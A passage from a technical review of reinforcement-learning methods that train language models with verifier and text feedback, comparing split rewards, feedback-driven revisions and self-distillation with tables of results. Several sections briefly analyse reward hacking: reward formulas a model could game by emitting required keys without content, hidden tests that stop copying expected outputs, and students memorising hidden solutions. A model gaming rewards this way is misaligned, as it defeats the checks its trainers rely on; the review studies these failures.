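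A failed purchase in WebShop, a simulated online shop, shows the same division. The customer wanted a tuxedo shirt, but the agent bought a T-shirt in the right colour and size, within budget. VICT credits the clicks that selected the colour and size but penalises the purchase.

With Qwen2.5-7B, VICT raised success from 77.6% to 93.7% on the household tasks and from 66.1% to 83.6% on WebShop. The gains were larger with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, at 18.2 and 24.9 points. On the original τ-bench with Qwen3-8B, VICT reached 56.6% on retail tasks and 45.1% on airline tasks, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% for GRPO.

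Li and colleagues also ran a placebo, in which they shuffled the links between checks and actions but kept the number of credited actions the same.

| How the 7B model received credit | Household tasks (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Shuffled links | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Credit only for final commitments | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Direct rewards for individual checks | 88.6 | 78.2 |
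| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

The placebo gained almost nothing, so corrections in arbitrary places do not explain the improvement. Direct rewards for the checks produced about two thirds of VICT's gain, and tracing them to actions added another five points. Some credit methods that don't use the verifier's internals also did well. HCAPO, which judges actions in hindsight, reached 91.4% on the household tasks, 2.3 points below VICT. In WebShop, the best such method was 7.4 points below VICT.

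### Does a number say enough?

The experiments with shuffled links in VICT and misplaced scores in VeriLogic directly support the claim that split rewards improve credit assignment. The claim that split rewards fit existing training code is also reasonable for VICT, which changes only the advantages. Adapting a verifier took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training on the two main benchmarks took 12% to 17% longer. Verifiable process rewards require more changes to the training code because they alter how the agent collects its attempts.

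Critics reply that a number at every step still doesn't show the model how to correct the error. Suppose an agent holding a cold egg proposes heating it only 5% of the time. If it makes four proposals, none of them will be to heat the egg in 81% of cases. If all four are legal, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that step. A message that the egg is still cold would point towards heating it, and self-distillation can turn such a message into a separate signal for each token.

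None of these studies tests that objection by training the same model on step scores and, separately, on the verifier's text. VeriLogic comes closest. Feeding Lean's error messages back at test time added 2.86 points to the model trained with path scores, about three times the gain from the path scores themselves, but the repairs also gave the model extra attempts. Cook and colleagues found that a model improved its answers more by reading its own checklist results than by criticising itself freely, but they didn't compare either kind of text with a numerical score.

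Yuan and colleagues' solver can identify the right action, so they could have given the model that action as an example to copy. They did not compare their method with imitation, so it is unclear whether converting a known answer into a reward of +1 helps or wastes information.

The other objection is that a model can exploit hand-set weights. Hu and Wu varied the weight on valid JSON. Halving it from 1.0 to 0.5 cut valid outputs from 92.1% to 76.4%. Doubling it instead barely changed validity but lowered structural accuracy from 89.7% to 85.4%. These results show that the weights matter, but not that the model exploited them.

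Their formulas leave room for reward hacking. An output with every required key but no recipe would get full scores for both structure and validity, and one component rewards markdown formatting even though the prompt forbids it. The trained model doesn't seem to have learned to omit the recipe, since its content score was 84.5%, compared with 80.0% for the fine-tuned model. VICT limits the risk by including the final result in every advantage, but Li and colleagues do not claim that its corrections leave the best strategy unchanged, and Yuan and colleagues make no general claim of this kind about their step scores.

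## Training on attempts revised after feedback

GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, but a model that reads the error messages may write a better second attempt, which a verifier can score. Methods built on this idea use text feedback to find better attempts and a scalar reward to decide which ones to reinforce.

Trained models differ in whether they still receive feedback when people use them. A coding agent can usually run tests, so training can improve how it responds to them. A model that answers mathematics questions usually has no critic, so training has to improve its first attempt.

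### Learning to use test results

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model has up to three attempts at each problem:

1. It writes a program, and the system runs the program on the problem's public tests.
2. If any test fails, the model reads the input, the expected output and the program's actual output (or the error message), then tries again.
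3. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the system also runs hidden tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for any response that contains no valid code.

The hidden tests stop the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs out of the feedback.

One problem is to find the largest remainder from dividing one number by another when both lie in a given range. For the range 8 to 26, the model's first program printed 13, and the feedback gave the correct value, 12. The second program tried every divisor and ran out of time on a larger range. After feedback about the timeout, the model wrote a third program that calculated the best divisor directly, and it passed every test.

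The table compares three independent attempts, a form of blind resampling, with three attempts that include feedback.

| Problems solved (%) | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 25.3 | 24.3 |

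Feedback made almost no difference before training, but afterward it added 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 for the large one. The small model got slightly worse at independent attempts, so its whole improvement depends on having feedback.

Gehring and colleagues also trained the 70B model on single attempts, using only the reward. That model solved 32.9% of the problems when it received feedback at test time, 7.2 percentage points less than the model trained with feedback. Fine-tuning on examples of successful repairs was less effective than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on successful runs from a collection of 313,639, the 70B model solved 27.2% of the problems.

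Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the messages by replacing them with test results from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The run still ended when the program passed the real public tests. The models repaired far fewer errors, and the drop in performance grew as they received more attempts. This is a placebo test like İşcan's, but on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The placebo isn't neutral, though, because results from another problem can mislead a model as well as fail to inform it.

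The chance of at least one success in ten runs fell only slightly with random feedback. Some of the improvement therefore came from trying more varied programs, which doesn't require a diagnosis. Before training, the models had often resubmitted the same program.

When another test withheld the messages during training, the 8B model solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for the full method. However, this version also had to write three programs every time, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

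The ability to use feedback carried over unevenly to simpler programming problems. On the benchmark HumanEval+, feedback added 1.8 points for the 70B model both before and after training. On MBPP+, the gain from feedback rose from 3.3 points to 4.6.

The feedback in these experiments came from running code on public tests that were already in the problem description. No stronger model wrote the messages, and they revealed no hidden answer. RLEF is therefore better evidence for the value of a verifier's report than methods that use a language model as critic.

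### Revising a group that failed

A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem usually reports only whether it is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, therefore add a critique. Their method, Critique-GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question, and each receives a critique and a reward of 0 or 1.
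2. If every attempt failed, the model revises each one after reading its critique.
3. The system adds a few revisions to the group, preferring correct ones, and computes the advantages over the enlarged group.

Suppose four attempts fail and one revision succeeds. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. The revision gets an advantage of 0.8, and each failure gets −0.2 instead of the 0 it would get without the revision.

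The update leaves the critique out of the prompt, so the model learns to produce the revised answer from the question alone. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that the model would have been unlikely to write.

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique: a statement that the solution is incorrect, that statement plus the reference answer, and a step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o. The fairest reward-only baseline is a simplified GRPO that, like Critique-GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation or penalize drift from the original model.

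| Average over eight benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Simplified GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and reference answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

With only a verdict and no diagnosis, the method achieved a little over 40% of its full gain on both models. The step-by-step critique added another 2.5 and 2.2 points, but it also changed the source of the reward from a comparison with the known answer to GPT-4o's verdict.

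Most of the average gain comes from two small mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B solved nine more of the 40 AMC problems and two more of the 30 AIME problems when trained with step-by-step critiques than when trained with simplified GRPO. Its average on the other six benchmarks rose by only 1.0 point, and Qwen3-8B's rose by 1.7 points.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B added the parts of the method one at a time. Including one random revision raised the average by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. The extra weight works only because there are revisions to learn from, but its effect shows that the results depend heavily on the update rule as well as the critique.

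Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, also save feedback for groups in which all the attempts fail. GPT-4o reads eight failed attempts and writes one message for the group, naming the main mistake and the steps to fix it, without revealing the answer. The system places the message at the start of the model's reasoning and draws eight new attempts, with up to two rounds of feedback. What happens next depends on the results:

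- **Some new attempts pass.** The system applies GRPO to the new group.
- **All of them pass.** GRPO can't use such a group, so a separate rule raises the probability of the new successes relative to the earlier failures.
- **All of them fail again.** After the last round, the system makes no update.

A modest improvement in the success rate can give many more groups at least one successful attempt to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. This probability is about 15% when q is 2%, and rises to about 83% if feedback raises q to 20%.

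| Average over eight benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

None of the models received feedback during this test. MulFeRL beat GRPO by about seven points on both models, while SDPO, a self-distillation method, scored about the same as GRPO. The comparison also retested Critique-GRPO, which beat simplified GRPO by 2.8 and 2.4 points here, compared with 4.4 and 3.8 in its own paper.

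MulFeRL's lead comes partly from extra computation, because it can make 24 attempts at a problem on which GRPO makes eight. A version that tries again after receiving only a verdict controls for the additional rounds. Li and colleagues trained such a version, and two of their experiments together isolate the effect of the training feedback. In both, the models received only a verdict at test time before making one more attempt.

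| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MulFeRL, verdict only | 43.1 | 64.4 |
| MulFeRL, full message | 47.3 | 69.1 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict only | 43.0 | 63.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, full message | 43.2 | 63.9 |

The content of the feedback message added more than four points for MulFeRL but almost nothing for Critique-GRPO. The second result conflicts with the Critique-GRPO paper, which reports gains of more than two points. The benefit of a diagnosis seems to depend heavily on how the training method uses the revised attempts.

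MulFeRL didn't teach Qwen3-4B to use feedback the way RLEF taught Llama to. Given a full message at test time, the MulFeRL model gained 3.7 points and the model trained with GRPO gained 3.5. Most of MulFeRL's advantage over GRPO was present without the message. A message with corrupted diagnoses lowered the MulFeRL model's score by 1.3 points, so the model did respond to the content.

### Teaching the first attempt to match the revision

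*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* assumes that the critic is available only during training. It presents one method that trains the model to make its first attempt match its revised attempt, and another that trains the model to predict the critique.

In the first method, the model attempts a problem, reads a critique and writes a revision. The advantage of the revision is

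advantage = reward of the revision − mean reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts passes, and the other three pass after revision. This formula subtracts the first attempts' mean reward, 0.25, from each revision's reward of 1, so each revision has an advantage of 0.75. The update then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original question. If the system compared the three revisions only with one another, each would have an advantage of zero, even though the feedback had helped fix all three.

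The model writes each revision after reading the critique, so an unbiased update would multiply the revision's contribution by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. These ratios become extreme for long answers. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.007. The method omits this correction, which introduces some bias but made training more stable and improved the final results.

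The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows the accuracy of the first attempt, without feedback.

| Accuracy (%) | GRPO | GRPO with feedback in the prompt | Matching revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
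| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The second column shows results from training on both attempts with ordinary GRPO. On most of these tasks, this training improved the second attempt but did little for the first, although it was enough to solve Binary Matrix. Using feedback to improve the first attempt generally required an objective designed for that purpose.

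The new methods also led in creative writing. On LitBench, where a language model scores stories from 1 to 10, matching revisions reached 8.80, compared with 6.83 for GRPO. Feedback Descent, which revises text without changing the model's weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench but only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, about the same as the untrained model.

Matching revisions worked less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when the critique was replaced by a one-sentence verdict on whether the attempt was correct. The critique's content therefore mattered, but it sometimes included the solution. In a Shortest Path example, the learner wrongly answered that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a valid route, and the learner turned the list into directions. In a mathematics example, the critique corrected an addition and gave the total, 56,841, which was the final answer.

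The critic's prompt contains no reference answer, so the critic worked out these solutions itself, and the learner trained on answers that relied on another model's reasoning. A fairer baseline would train the learner directly on solutions written by Qwen3-235B, but the paper doesn't include one. It is also unclear how well the method of predicting critiques carries over to other models. When Li and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the critic, the method scored 0.5 points below GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 points above it on Qwen3-4B.

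### How much comes from a stronger critic?

Li and colleagues varied the critic while training the same model, Qwen3-4B. GRPO scored 61.2% without any critic.

| Who wrote the feedback | MulFeRL (%) | Critique-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3 | 58.2 |
| The original Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.8 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 63.7 |

With a weaker model as critic, MulFeRL's advantage over GRPO disappeared and Critique-GRPO did worse than GRPO. When the model criticised its own attempts, MulFeRL kept about 60% of its gain, so a stronger critic helps but is not essential. Critique-GRPO kept almost none.

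Li and colleagues also trained the models to imitate GPT-4o's outputs, with about the same spending on GPT-4o, and reached 44.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and 66.2% with Qwen3-4B. These scores were about two points below MulFeRL's but above those of every other feedback method they tested. Much of the gain from a GPT-4o critic might therefore be available without critiques.

These figures should be read with some caution. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of half a percentage point. The AMC scores in the main comparison meet this condition, but many in the supporting experiments do not, including 47.61% for the distilled Qwen2.5-7B. The verdict-only comparison above is one of the supporting experiments.

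The Critique-GRPO paper gives a more favourable account of self-criticism. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it learned from its own critiques, almost the same as the 68.3% it averaged with GPT-4o's critiques. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with critiques from a seven-billion-parameter model trained as a critic than with GPT-4o's, averaging 48.0% against 47.1%. A critic's skill may matter more than its size, but the two papers disagree about whether a model of this size can criticise itself well enough to benefit.

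In the same paper, seeing the correct answer without an explanation did little to help a model fix its mistakes. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. With step-by-step critiques, it corrected at least one attempt on 55% of those questions. It did so on only 7% when told that its solution was wrong, and on the same share when also shown the correct answer. In the paper's formula, the step-by-step critic receives the question and the attempt but no reference answer, so the extra help came from the critic's own analysis.

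### Training the critic alongside the model

STRIDE trains a critic during the process instead of relying on a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues pair a generator, which solves problems, with a verifier that comments on each step of a solution. One pair uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, and the other uses Llama-3.1-8B for both.

Training alternates among three activities in a ratio of 9 to 3 to 1:

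1. The generator trains with ordinary GRPO on the correctness of its final answers.
2. The verifier writes comments on a solution and then judges the whole solution. Its reward depends only on whether that judgement is right, so nobody has to label individual steps.
3. The generator retries problems it failed, guided by the verifier's comments.

In the third activity, the system restarts the solution from the first step the verifier marks as wrong and from every earlier step. If the first error is at step 4, the system creates four restart points. At step 4, the generator uses the verifier's explanation of the error to correct the step. At steps 1 to 3, it continues from the reasoning before that step and tries a different route. The earlier restarts are for cases where the verifier flags an error later than it occurred, or where a valid step didn't lead to a solution.

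The reward for a retry depends only on whether its final answer is correct. If a mistaken comment makes every retry fail, all the advantages are zero and the comment has no effect on the generator. Zhang and colleagues say the design guarantees harmless improvement, but this is too strong, because a retry can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and the update would still reinforce that reasoning. The verifier can likewise receive its reward for rejecting a wrong solution even if it misidentifies the faulty step.

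STRIDE's main baseline, TANGO, also trains a verifier that comments on each step, but it converts the comments into numerical step rewards. Zhang and colleagues report that STRIDE outperformed both TANGO and outcome-only GRPO, and that it learned from problems the generator had never solved. The comparison with TANGO comes closer to testing text against step scores than the split-reward studies did, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text because the extra restart points are another difference between the methods.

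### Asking for a response that would earn praise

A feedback-conditional policy learns to produce a response when given the question and the feedback that response received. It trains on the original responses, without revised attempts or a scalar reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* places it in a family of methods, including 2025 work by Luo and colleagues, that treat feedback as a goal in hindsight.

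For example, one training item might pair the comment "correct and clearly explained" with a good proof, and another might pair "the second step divides by zero" with a faulty one. The model learns from both because each response fits its comment. At test time, the user gives the model a new question along with the kind of praise a good response would earn.

Bayes' rule shows what this training aims for:

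P(response | question, praise) ∝ P(response | question) × P(praise | question, response)

The first factor on the right is how likely the original model was to write the response, and the second is how likely the response was to receive the praise. The trained model should therefore favour responses that the original model was already likely to write and that the critic was likely to praise.

If the feedback is an exact verdict, the second factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In the ideal case, asking the model for a response labelled "correct" then gives the same result as a simple scalar method that discards failed attempts and trains on the rest. Any advantage over that method must come from richer feedback, or from what the model learns by connecting failures with their descriptions.

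The formula also implies that the method is weak on the hardest problems. If the original model almost never solves a problem, the data contain almost no correct responses to it paired with praise. The model would have to combine what it learned from praise on other problems with what it learned from criticism on this one. Critique-GRPO, MulFeRL and STRIDE deal with such problems more directly, because they use the criticism to produce a correct response and then train on that response.

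## Self-distillation: training a model on its own predictions after it has seen the error

Self-distillation lets a model learn from feedback without writing a revised answer. The model rescores its original answer with the error message added to its prompt. Training then moves the predictions it made without the message towards the ones it makes with it.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. Each training step works as follows:

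1. The model answers a question several times, with only the question in its prompt.
2. The environment checks each answer and returns its output, such as an error message.
3. The system adds this feedback to the prompt, and the same model computes how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. It generates no new text.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions without feedback move towards the predictions with feedback.

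The model therefore has two roles. It is the student when it sees only the question, and the teacher when it also sees the feedback. The loss adds up the gap between their predictions at every position t of the answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, x is the question, f is the feedback and y_<t is the part of the answer before that token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

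The resulting update has the same form as a GRPO update, with a different advantage. For each possible next token v,

advantage of v = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ]

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.6 to a token it wrote, and seeing the error message lowers that probability to 0.1. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, so training makes it less likely. If the message raises another token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, that token's advantage is log(0.5/0.05) = +2.30. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in the answer, and none to the alternative token, because the model never wrote it.

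In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and its code included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Most of the model's predictions barely changed, but those for the tokens that set the end of the range shifted. The feedback didn't identify the faulty line or include corrected code, so the model located the error itself.

Rescoring an answer is much faster than generating one, so SDPO adds little computing time. However, it needs a stable teacher. When the teacher used the student's latest weights at every step, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher that kept its initial weights, and 49.3% with one whose weights slowly followed the student's.

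### The coding result

The main test used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after 80 steps of GRPO, and 48.8% after 80 steps of SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the same teacher wrote new answers with the feedback in its prompt and the student was fine-tuned on the successful ones. This reached 42.7% but needed twice as many generated answers per step. In this experiment, rescoring the original answers worked better than imitating corrected ones.

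SDPO outperformed GRPO slightly with Qwen3-0.6B and by more with bigger Qwen3 models, but it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher, so it works poorly when the model can't interpret the error message. Blending the two methods, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage, clearly improved on SDPO for the 0.6B model but slightly reduced accuracy for the 8B model.

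### How much the error messages add

SDPO uses different information from GRPO and assigns credit more finely. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it received the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which suggests that the information helps. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further, so the finer credit seems to help too.

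If one attempt at a question succeeds, SDPO shows it to the teacher, along with any error text, when the teacher rescores the failures. Hübotter and colleagues tested the use of successful attempts alone on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology with both models tested. SDPO can therefore gain from a pass-or-fail verifier by using a successful answer to identify errors in a failed one.

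A further experiment on the coding problems varied what the teacher read.

| What the teacher read besides the question | Teacher before training (%) | Student after 60 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

These figures come from step 60, while GRPO's 41.2% comes from step 80. GRPO was probably still improving, so its accuracy at step 60 was likely somewhat lower. Even so, the figures don't show that error output alone, at 39.9%, beat the scalar reward. A successful attempt alone was at most slightly ahead of GRPO. Self-distillation had a clear advantage only when both were available, and adding error output to successful attempts raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

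The prompt template suggests why the combination works. It includes the error output only when every attempt at the question has failed. If the experiment followed this template, error messages provided a signal on questions where GRPO provides none and there is no successful attempt to learn from. This would also explain why adding error output helped the student so much but barely changed the teacher's initial accuracy.

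Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the student's accuracy by 3.8 points. The teacher became more likely to produce the same result, much as the small models repeated failed calls when those calls were in their context.

The most direct evidence that error messages help comes from training on one hard question at a time. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine questions on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. Until the first success, error output is the only feedback SDPO's teacher receives.

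| Method, with up to 2,750 attempts | Found a solution (%) |
|---|---|
| SDPO, updating the weights after each batch of 16 | 53.2 |
| Blind resampling | 41.5 |
| Earlier feedback kept in the prompt | 35.6 |

The same kind of feedback helped more when it was used to update the model's weights than when it was kept in the prompt, perhaps because the prompt ran out of room after about 1,000 attempts on average. Training could help even when the teacher (the model after seeing the feedback) did not know the answer. On most of the hard questions, the teacher's accuracy after reading the first feedback was zero.

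The advantage was uneven, though. Blind resampling found its first solution sooner on average for eight of the 19 questions in a combined set, which included ten less difficult ones. The experiment also had no placebo, such as error messages from other questions.

### Information the student will never have

The teacher's advantage comes from information that the student won't have when it answers new questions after training. The student might learn to reason better, or to behave as if it had that information.

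*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second outcome in a model whose teacher had read full worked solutions. In one answer, the trained model wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", although its prompt contained no such solution. This leakage became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

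Their explanation is that the student has to make one prediction where the teacher makes several. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, one by factoring and one by substitution, and the next word names the method. The teacher gives "factor" a probability of 0.9 when it is shown the factoring solution and 0.1 when it is shown the other. The student's input doesn't indicate which solution the teacher was shown, so its best prediction is 0.5, which never matches the teacher's.

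Yang and colleagues prove that the expected loss splits into two parts:

loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; hidden information)

The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the hidden information reveals about the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. In the example, it is 0.53 bits. The student's weights don't affect this term, so training can't reduce it.

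A constant term has no effect on the average update, but each update still pulls the student towards the solution the teacher read. These pulls average to zero across solutions. Yang and colleagues argue that they need not cancel during training, because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. Once the student is close to the average teacher, the pulls dominate, and the student can make further progress on its training questions only by memorising which hidden solution goes with each question. The proof covers the minimum loss and the size of the pulls, but not the memorisation, which is an interpretation that fits the leakage they measured.

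The formula applies to the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. SDPO's coding runs used the reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability. One student still can't match several teachers under that loss, but the minimum loss is no longer the mutual information.

Execution feedback may also be less risky than a worked solution. A message about a division by zero describes a fault that the student could have found by checking its own code. The main criterion in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review focused on mathematical reasoning, is that hidden information is safe if the student could reconstruct it without help. Robert and Qader rank final answers and worked solutions as the riskiest kinds and error feedback among the safest, but warn that the ranking has only partial support. For execution feedback, they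 rely on SDPO's own coding result, so its rank depends on whether that result holds for new problems.

### Training problems and new problems

Nine months after SDPO, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that SDPO's coding evaluation reuses the training problems. The model was trained on all the problems with half of each problem's tests, then scored on the same problems with all their tests. This score shows whether its programs pass additional tests, but not whether the model has become better at programming.

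Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained three models on only one half, for 200 steps with four seeds each. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, training problems with unseen tests | +18.4 | +17.2 | +16.7 |
| SDPO, new problems | −2.5 | −0.5 | −9.9 |
| GRPO, new problems | +3.7 | +4.9 | +2.6 |

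The model trained with SDPO learned to solve its training problems, even when checked with tests it had not seen, but it didn't improve on new problems. It also produced fewer distinct programs for each training problem than the model trained with GRPO, which is consistent with memorising solutions.

The original comparison also ended while SDPO was ahead. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead on training problems at 80 steps with all three models, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. By step 200 with Qwen3-8B, GRPO solved 46.2% of the training problems when checked with unseen tests, compared with 44.0% for SDPO.

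Half of LiveCodeBench v6 is only about 65 problems, so a three-point difference is about two problems. SDPO might memorise less if it trained on thousands, but the size of the set can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same set and improved on new problems. The experiment also doesn't show which information caused the trouble, because the teacher read both error output and successful attempts.

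SDPO's losses outside the training domain may come partly from the successful attempts shown to the teacher, since the teacher had no error text in science or tool use. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately in five domains, four sciences and tool use. On new questions from the training domain, SDPO and GRPO were almost equal, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. Training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Training on tool use reversed the pattern, with SDPO raising accuracy elsewhere by 0.9 points and GRPO lowering it by 2.1.

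Hübotter and colleagues found little forgetting after training on code. Average performance on other kinds of task fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Those runs lasted only 80 steps, at a tenth of the learning rate used in their science experiments, which may account for some of the difference.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would most increase reward on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A small step raises expected reward on the new problems only if the similarity is positive.

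| Similarity to the reward gradient on new coding problems | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.42 | +0.06 |

SDPO's updates were nearly identical across seeds, while GRPO's varied widely. SDPO's signal is therefore as steady as claimed, but it is only weakly related to reward on new problems. The measurement covers only the start of training, and the Qwen3-8B result is the only one for SDPO that is clearly below zero.

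Yang and colleagues also found no advantage for SDPO over GRPO, as in the MulFeRL tests. A model trained on problems with images averaged 52.7% with SDPO and 53.9% with GRPO. These results are not an objection to the single-question experiment, because its aim was to solve the question used for training.

### Placebo tests of worked solutions

The remaining evidence mostly concerns a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem. This evidence shows whether information hidden from the student helps the teacher guide it, but it doesn't test error messages.

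In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher had a second advantage. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a separate thinking block before answering, and the teacher used this mode while the student did not. Adhinarta and colleagues varied both advantages. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking turned off, which was 19.3% before training.

| What the teacher read besides the problem | Teacher thinking on (%) | Teacher thinking off (%) |
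|---|---|---|
| Its worked solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Nothing | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Giving the teacher the correct solution helped the student no more than giving the teacher the placebo. When the teacher used thinking, the student did best if the teacher had no solution at all. The student apparently learned to reason at length even with thinking turned off. In one setting, almost 70% of its answers contained a marker that closes a thinking block, although the block was already closed.

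In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) investigated why a teacher that can see the solution may still be a poor guide. Seeing the solution did help the teacher solve problems. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times in a row, its accuracy rose from 0% to 58.6% when it could read the solution. When it continued from a passage that contained an error, it recovered 88.5% of the time with the solution and 63.0% without it.

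However, the solution didn't reliably help the teacher find the error. Across three model sizes, teachers with the solution recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error. A teacher can recover by following the solution without noticing the earlier error. This test asked for an explicit judgement, while self-distillation uses changes in token probabilities, so Qiu and Agarwal also checked those. The gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities was generally no larger on incorrect answers than on correct ones.

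Separate training runs also confirmed the placebo result. Students of a thinking teacher scored higher when the teacher saw only the problem. The difference was 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, it was 1.4 points and could have been due to chance.

Worked solutions can still help. Purified OPSD estimates how the teacher would respond to the solution without the problem, and discounts that part of the teacher's signal. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, students trained this way finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while those trained with standard OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below theirs.

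Robert and Qader describe another drawback of showing the teacher a solution. Because the teacher has seen the solution, it assigns low probabilities to words that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to avoid these words and to reconsider its approach less. In one study they cite, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. They advise against using self-distillation in production without safeguards.

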